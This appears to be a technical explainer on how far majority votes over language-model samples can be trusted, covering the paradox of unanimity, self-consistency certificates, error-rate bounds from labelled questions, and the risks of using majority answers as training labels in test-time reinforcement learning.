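Suppose n independent samples answer a yes-or-no question, each is right with a known probability p, and the vote is a to b in favour of "yes". If "yes" is correct, this result has probability C(n, a) · pᵃ · (1 − p)ᵇ. If "no" is correct, it has probability C(n, a) · pᵇ · (1 − p)ᵃ. The first probability is (p/(1 − p))ᵈ times the second, where d = a − b is the lead. If the two answers were equally likely before the vote, the majority is right with probability

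1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

Sasahara and colleagues apply this to 14 samples with p = 0.7. Before seeing the votes, a user should expect the majority to be right with probability 93.8%. If the vote is 8 to 6, that probability falls to 84.5%, so it is reasonable to trust a narrow majority less.

This formula depends only on the lead, so votes of 2 to 0 and 51 to 49 also give 84.5%. But a model with p = 0.7 would almost never produce a 51 to 49 vote, since about 70 of its 100 samples should be right. Such a vote is evidence that p is not 0.7 on this question.

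The probability that a vote is right also depends on what the user expects the answer to be. If "yes" is correct on only one in ten questions of this kind, an 8 to 6 vote for "yes" has a 0.38 probability of being right.

### If p is unknown

An 8 to 6 vote, in either direction, has probability C(14, 8) · [p⁸(1 − p)⁶ + p⁶(1 − p)⁸]. Replacing p with 1 − p leaves this probability unchanged, and the same is true of every other split. A model that is right 70% of the time is therefore as likely to produce any given split as one that is wrong 70% of the time.

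Vote splits don't reveal how often the majority is right, even over many questions. Suppose one model has accuracy 0.9 on every question, and another has accuracy 0.9 on 80% of questions and 0.1 on the rest. Each split, such as 9 to 0 or 8 to 1, is as common with one model as with the other. But a large majority is almost always right with the first model and right only 80% of the time with the second.

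To get from a split to a probability, a user needs to know how p(x) varies over questions. As before, let w(p) be the share of questions on which the model has accuracy p. After a vote of a to b, the majority is right with probability

the sum of w(p) · pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ, divided by the sum of w(p) · [pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ + pᵇ(1 − p)ᵃ].

If a share m of a very large number of samples back the majority answer, this becomes

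w(m) / [w(m) + w(1 − m)].

The more questions with accuracy 0.9 outnumber questions with accuracy 0.1, the more a 90% majority can be trusted. Dietrich and Spiekermann assume that, for every m above one half, questions with accuracy m are at least as common as questions with accuracy 1 − m. Under this assumption, every majority is at least as likely to be right as wrong. But we cannot tell from the votes whether the assumption holds, because they would look the same if w(m) and w(1 − m), the shares of questions with those accuracies, were swapped.

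### When unanimity is a warning

Suppose a model has accuracy 0.9 on 90% of questions and 0.05 on the other 10%. The table gives the probability that all samples agree and, when they do, the probability that they are right.

| Samples | All agree | Right, if all agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 74% | 88% |
| 5 | 61% | 87% |
| 20 | 15% | 75% |
| 50 | 1.2% | 38% |

The majority of 50 samples is still right on about 90% of all questions. But all 50 samples agree on only 0.5% of the questions the model usually gets right, compared with 7.7% of those it usually gets wrong, because its errors are more consistent than its correct answers. A majority with a few votes against it is therefore more likely to be right than a nearly unanimous one. A 49 to 1 vote is right 56% of the time, and a 45 to 5 vote is right 96% of the time.

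Gunn and colleagues (2016) analysed this effect, known as the paradox of unanimity, in *Too good to be true*. In one of their examples, a witness at a fair police line-up picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But one line-up in a hundred is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, and witnesses then pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are initially equally likely, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% after three witnesses have all picked the suspect. It then falls as more witnesses agree, because a long run of agreement suggests a biased line-up. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a Talmudic rule that a defendant went free if all the judges of the Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, voted to convict.

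In the line-up, more witnesses lower the probability of guilt towards 50%, because a biased line-up provides no evidence about the suspect. The model's answers can be worse than uninformative. In the example above, a unanimous vote across 100 samples is right only 4% of the time.

The paradox depends on errors being more consistent than correct answers. If the model had accuracy 0.95 on 90% of questions and 0.1 on the rest, a unanimous vote of 50 would be right 99% of the time. Some evidence suggests that agreement is usually a good sign in mathematics. The project page for *Certified Self-Consistency* reports that votes on MATH-500 tended to agree more on easier problems. But when the frontier models in the LSAT study missed a question, they usually gave the same wrong answer all five times, so agreement alone would not have exposed those errors.

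### What a certificate of self-consistency covers

Several methods are meant to certify the result of a vote without an answer key. *Certified Self-Consistency* (Cordero-Encinar and Duncan, 2025) introduced one of them, a stopping rule called the Martingale Majority Certificate. A program draws samples one at a time and compares the leading answer with the runner-up and with all the other answers combined. It stops once the evidence for both leads is strong enough. The probability that it stops on an answer other than the modal one is at most a level chosen in advance, such as 5%.

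A betting argument lets the program check after every sample and stop when the result looks good, which an ordinary significance test would not allow. *Realized versus Population Reliability* (Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe, 2026) describes a simple version. The program first chooses a candidate answer from a few pilot samples. It then starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets a fixed fraction of it, say half, that the next sample will match the candidate. A match multiplies the money by 1.5, and a miss by 0.5. If the model gives the candidate with probability one half or less, the bets are not in the program's favour, and by Ville's inequality the money has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. Eight matches in a row bring it to 25.6 units, which certifies at the 5% level that the model gives the candidate more than half the time.

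The argument never uses the correct answer. According to the project page, the number of samples needed is roughly

2(q + r) / (q − r)² · ln(1/ε),

where q and r are the probabilities of the modal answer and the runner-up, and ε is the permitted probability of error. For q = 0.7, r = 0.3 and ε = 0.05, this is about 37 samples, whether the answer with probability 0.7 is right or wrong. *CITE* (2026), which introduces a related method, describes its certificate as "a guarantee distinct from answer correctness".

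The two methods also differ in which modal answers they can certify. The Martingale Majority Certificate requires the modal answer to be more likely than all the others combined, whereas *CITE* only requires it to be more likely than each of them. If the modal answer has probability 0.3 and seven others have 0.1 each, only *CITE* can certify it.

A certificate for one question also does not extend to a model's answers in general. Agbeyegbe and Agbeyegbe tested Claude Haiku 4.5. They used pilot samples to choose a candidate answer to each question, then counted how often further samples matched it. The average match rate was 98% on GSM8K but only about 42% on AIME. The betting test still certified a majority answer on 24% of the AIME questions. Those certificates can all be sound, since a model's samples can strongly favor one answer on some questions and no answer on others. To support a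 claim about the average question, the program has to bet once per question rather than once per sample.

### Votes on questions without a checker

*Consensus is Not Verification* (Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether voting makes models more accurate on questions where no program can check the answer. The test used 100 questions each from BoolQ (factual questions), Com2Sense (common sense) and Predict-the-Future (events after the models' training data ended), plus 35 yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). Five openly available models with 4 to 235 billion parameters answered each question 25 times at each of two temperatures.

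The study includes votes within one model and votes pooled over all five models. The table covers only the within-model votes, at temperature 1.0, averaged over the models. Com2Sense has results for only four models.

| Benchmark | One sample | Majority of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 72.0% | 73.6% |
| Predict-the-Future | 50.7% | 50.1% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 19.7% | 18.9% |
| Com2Sense | 63.7% | 46.4% |

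Voting changed little on the first three benchmarks, but with so few questions, the study could easily miss a modest gain. For a single model on 100 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the majority's accuracy extends eight to ten percentage points either way.

The large fall on Com2Sense is probably not a real effect of voting. For GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy drops from 62.5% with one sample to 38.9% with the majority vote. For both figures to be right, an average of at least 39% of the samples must have been correct on the questions the majority got wrong. Votes that close would often come out differently when repeated, but the majority answers at the two temperatures differed in only 1.5% of cases on this benchmark.

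Humanity's Last Exam is also unusual because its makers screened out questions that leading models could answer. Accuracy far below 50% on its yes-or-no questions shows that models usually get some of these questions wrong, but it doesn't show how common such questions are in general.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the failure of voting to correlated errors, an explanation that fits votes pooled across models better than votes from one model. When they pooled 125 votes from the five models, no way of combining them was consistently more accurate than a single sample. Different models also tended to choose the same letter when asked to pick from A to D after a string of random characters, which shared knowledge cannot explain because the task had no correct answer. Their agreement above chance was up to 0.35, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

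They point out that, for votes from one model, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases. But independent samples would show the same stability whenever the model clearly prefers one answer. The simpler explanation is that the preferred answer is often wrong. They also credit the success of voting in mathematics to programs that check answers, but PaLM-540B's gain on GSM8K came from a vote with no checker, and the answer key was used only to measure the result.

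They also tried a rule called Surprisingly Popular, which uses more than the vote counts. Each voter gives an answer and predicts how the others will vote, and the rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose 80% of people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect 95% to agree. The other 20% know it is Harrisburg but expect 80% to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 92%, but it gets only 80%, so the rule correctly rejects it.

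This rule could distinguish a wrong majority from a right one, but only if the voters who know the truth also predict that the majority will be wrong. With samples from one model, the rule did about as well as a plain majority vote. The rule was right on 74.0% of BoolQ questions and 19.3% of questions from Humanity's Last Exam.

### What labelled questions add

A tester who has an answer key for other questions from the same source can estimate the vote's accuracy by running it on those questions and counting how often it is right. Li and Long use such a count to bound the error rate. They ran gpt-4.1-mini on 659 labelled GSM8K problems with votes over one, three, five and nine samples, and chose the vote over five, which had the lowest error rate, 3.9%. They certify, with 95% confidence, that this vote's true error rate on such problems is at most 10.9%. On the other half of the benchmark,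 the error rate was again 3.9%.

The certificate allows for the fact that a tester may try several settings, watch the results come in and stop at a convenient moment. Let e be the observed error rate, E the true one, M the number of settings, n the number of labelled problems and δ the permitted probability of failure. If the tester treats all settings equally in advance, then with probability at least 1 − δ, whenever e is no larger than E,

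e · ln(e/E) + (1 − e) · ln((1 − e)/(1 − E)) ≤ [ln M + ln(2√n · n(n + 1)/δ)] / n.

The left side measures how far e is from E. With M = 4, n = 659 and δ = 0.05, the right side is about 0.032, and the largest E that satisfies the inequality is 0.109. Much of the gap between 3.9% and 10.9% arises because the bound allows the tester to stop at any time. If the tester fixes the number of problems in advance, a similar formula gives 6.6%.

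Ignoring the selection is riskier. When Li and Long chose the best of 25 settings on 150 problems and calculated an ordinary 95% upper bound on its error rate, the error rate on the remaining problems exceeded the bound in 22.5% of trials. Certifying a low error rate also takes many labels. With four settings and a true error rate of 2%, a tester needs about 4,100 labelled problems to certify an error rate of at most 4%.

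The guarantee is an average over all questions from the same source, whether their votes are unanimous or narrow. To learn how far to trust a particular split, a tester can group the labelled questions by how the votes split. If 300 labelled questions had unanimous votes and all 300 unanimous answers were right, the error rate of unanimous votes is below 1% with 95% confidence. This grouping would detect the paradox of unanimity if it were present, but each group needs enough labelled questions.

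Labels can also help a model decide when not to answer. In *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026), voters use feedback on past questions to estimate the probability that their accuracy exceeds one half, and abstain if that probability is too low. A voter who starts out considering every accuracy equally likely, then gets three answers right and two wrong, would put the probability at about 66%. With human voters or different models, this removes the weakest from the group. Samples from one model share the same record, so they would all vote or all abstain.

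### Questions too hard to label

Sometimes nobody can supply the labels because the questions are too hard for the people who would have to answer them. Testing on easier questions instead would probably give too favourable a result. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of questions with a wrong majority answer rises sharply with difficulty.

Disagreement between votes can show that a model is unreliable, even without an answer key. Let p(x) be the probability that a sample answers yes-or-no question x correctly, and let s be the average of p(x) over all questions. The probability that two independent samples disagree on a randomly chosen question is the average of 2p(x)(1 − p(x)), which cannot exceed 2s(1 − s). If samples disagree 42% of the time, the average accuracy s must lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Agreement does not show that a model is accurate,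 because samples that never disagree are compatible with any average accuracy from 0 to 1.

Sasahara and colleagues leave open whether, without labels, the change in vote splits as voters are added could be used to distinguish dependence between voters from differences in question difficulty. A solution would add little for samples from one model, because the sampling procedure already makes the votes independent on each question. The user would still not know on which questions the most common answer is right.

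Finding out whether the majority answer is correct takes evidence from outside the votes. For a forecast, the user can wait for the outcome. For other questions, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest looking up sources, running code, asking people for feedback or training a separate checker on labelled evidence. Some of these methods work even when nobody could have produced the answer, because checking a solution can be much easier than finding one.

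### Majority answers as training labels

Test-time reinforcement learning uses the majority answer as a label because no other label is available. According to the project page for *Certified Self-Consistency*, if training rewards the modal answer and penalises drift from the original model, the ideal result is the original distribution of answers with the modal answer's probability multiplied by a factor above 1 and all the probabilities then rescaled to sum to one.

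Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.40, the correct answer 0.35 and the other answers 0.25 in total. With a factor of 5, one round of training raises the wrong answer to 0.77 and lowers the correct one to 0.13. A second round lowers the correct answer to 0.03. If the correct answer had started at 0.40, it would have risen to 0.77 instead. Agreement increases equally in both cases, so a certificate of self-consistency takes fewer samples after training whether or not the certified answer is correct.

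*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* reports an extreme case in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model, was trained on problems from the 2025 AIME contest, where its majority answers were almost always wrong. During training, the share of samples giving the modal answer rose towards 100%, while accuracy on the validation problems fell to zero. Someone who monitored only agreement would have thought the training was working. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that most proposed remedies overlook how majority-vote labels get worse during training. Wu, Tan and colleagues, in *Beyond Majority Voting*, observe that correct solutions to complex tasks are often in the minority, so majority labels undervalue them.

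Labels with little support can have an outsized effect on training. One common training method rescales rewards within each batch of samples. According to *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026), if a fraction f of the samples match the most common answer, each of them gets a weight of √((1 − f)/f). That weight is 0.5 when 80% match and 2 when only 20% do, so each matching sample gets four times the weight in the case with less support. The paper proposes rewarding an answer only when it has a large share of the votes and a clear lead. This avoids labels based on scattered votes, but it still rewards wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

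Training a second model to check the answers does not help if its training labels come from the same votes. *TRUER* (2026) warns that wrong majorities can then spread into the checker. It instead uses a separate model to correct the rewards. The researchers freeze this model before training on the new questions begins, so they need no correct answers to those questions. The corrections can still fail if the new questions produce kinds of error that the model has not learned to recognise.
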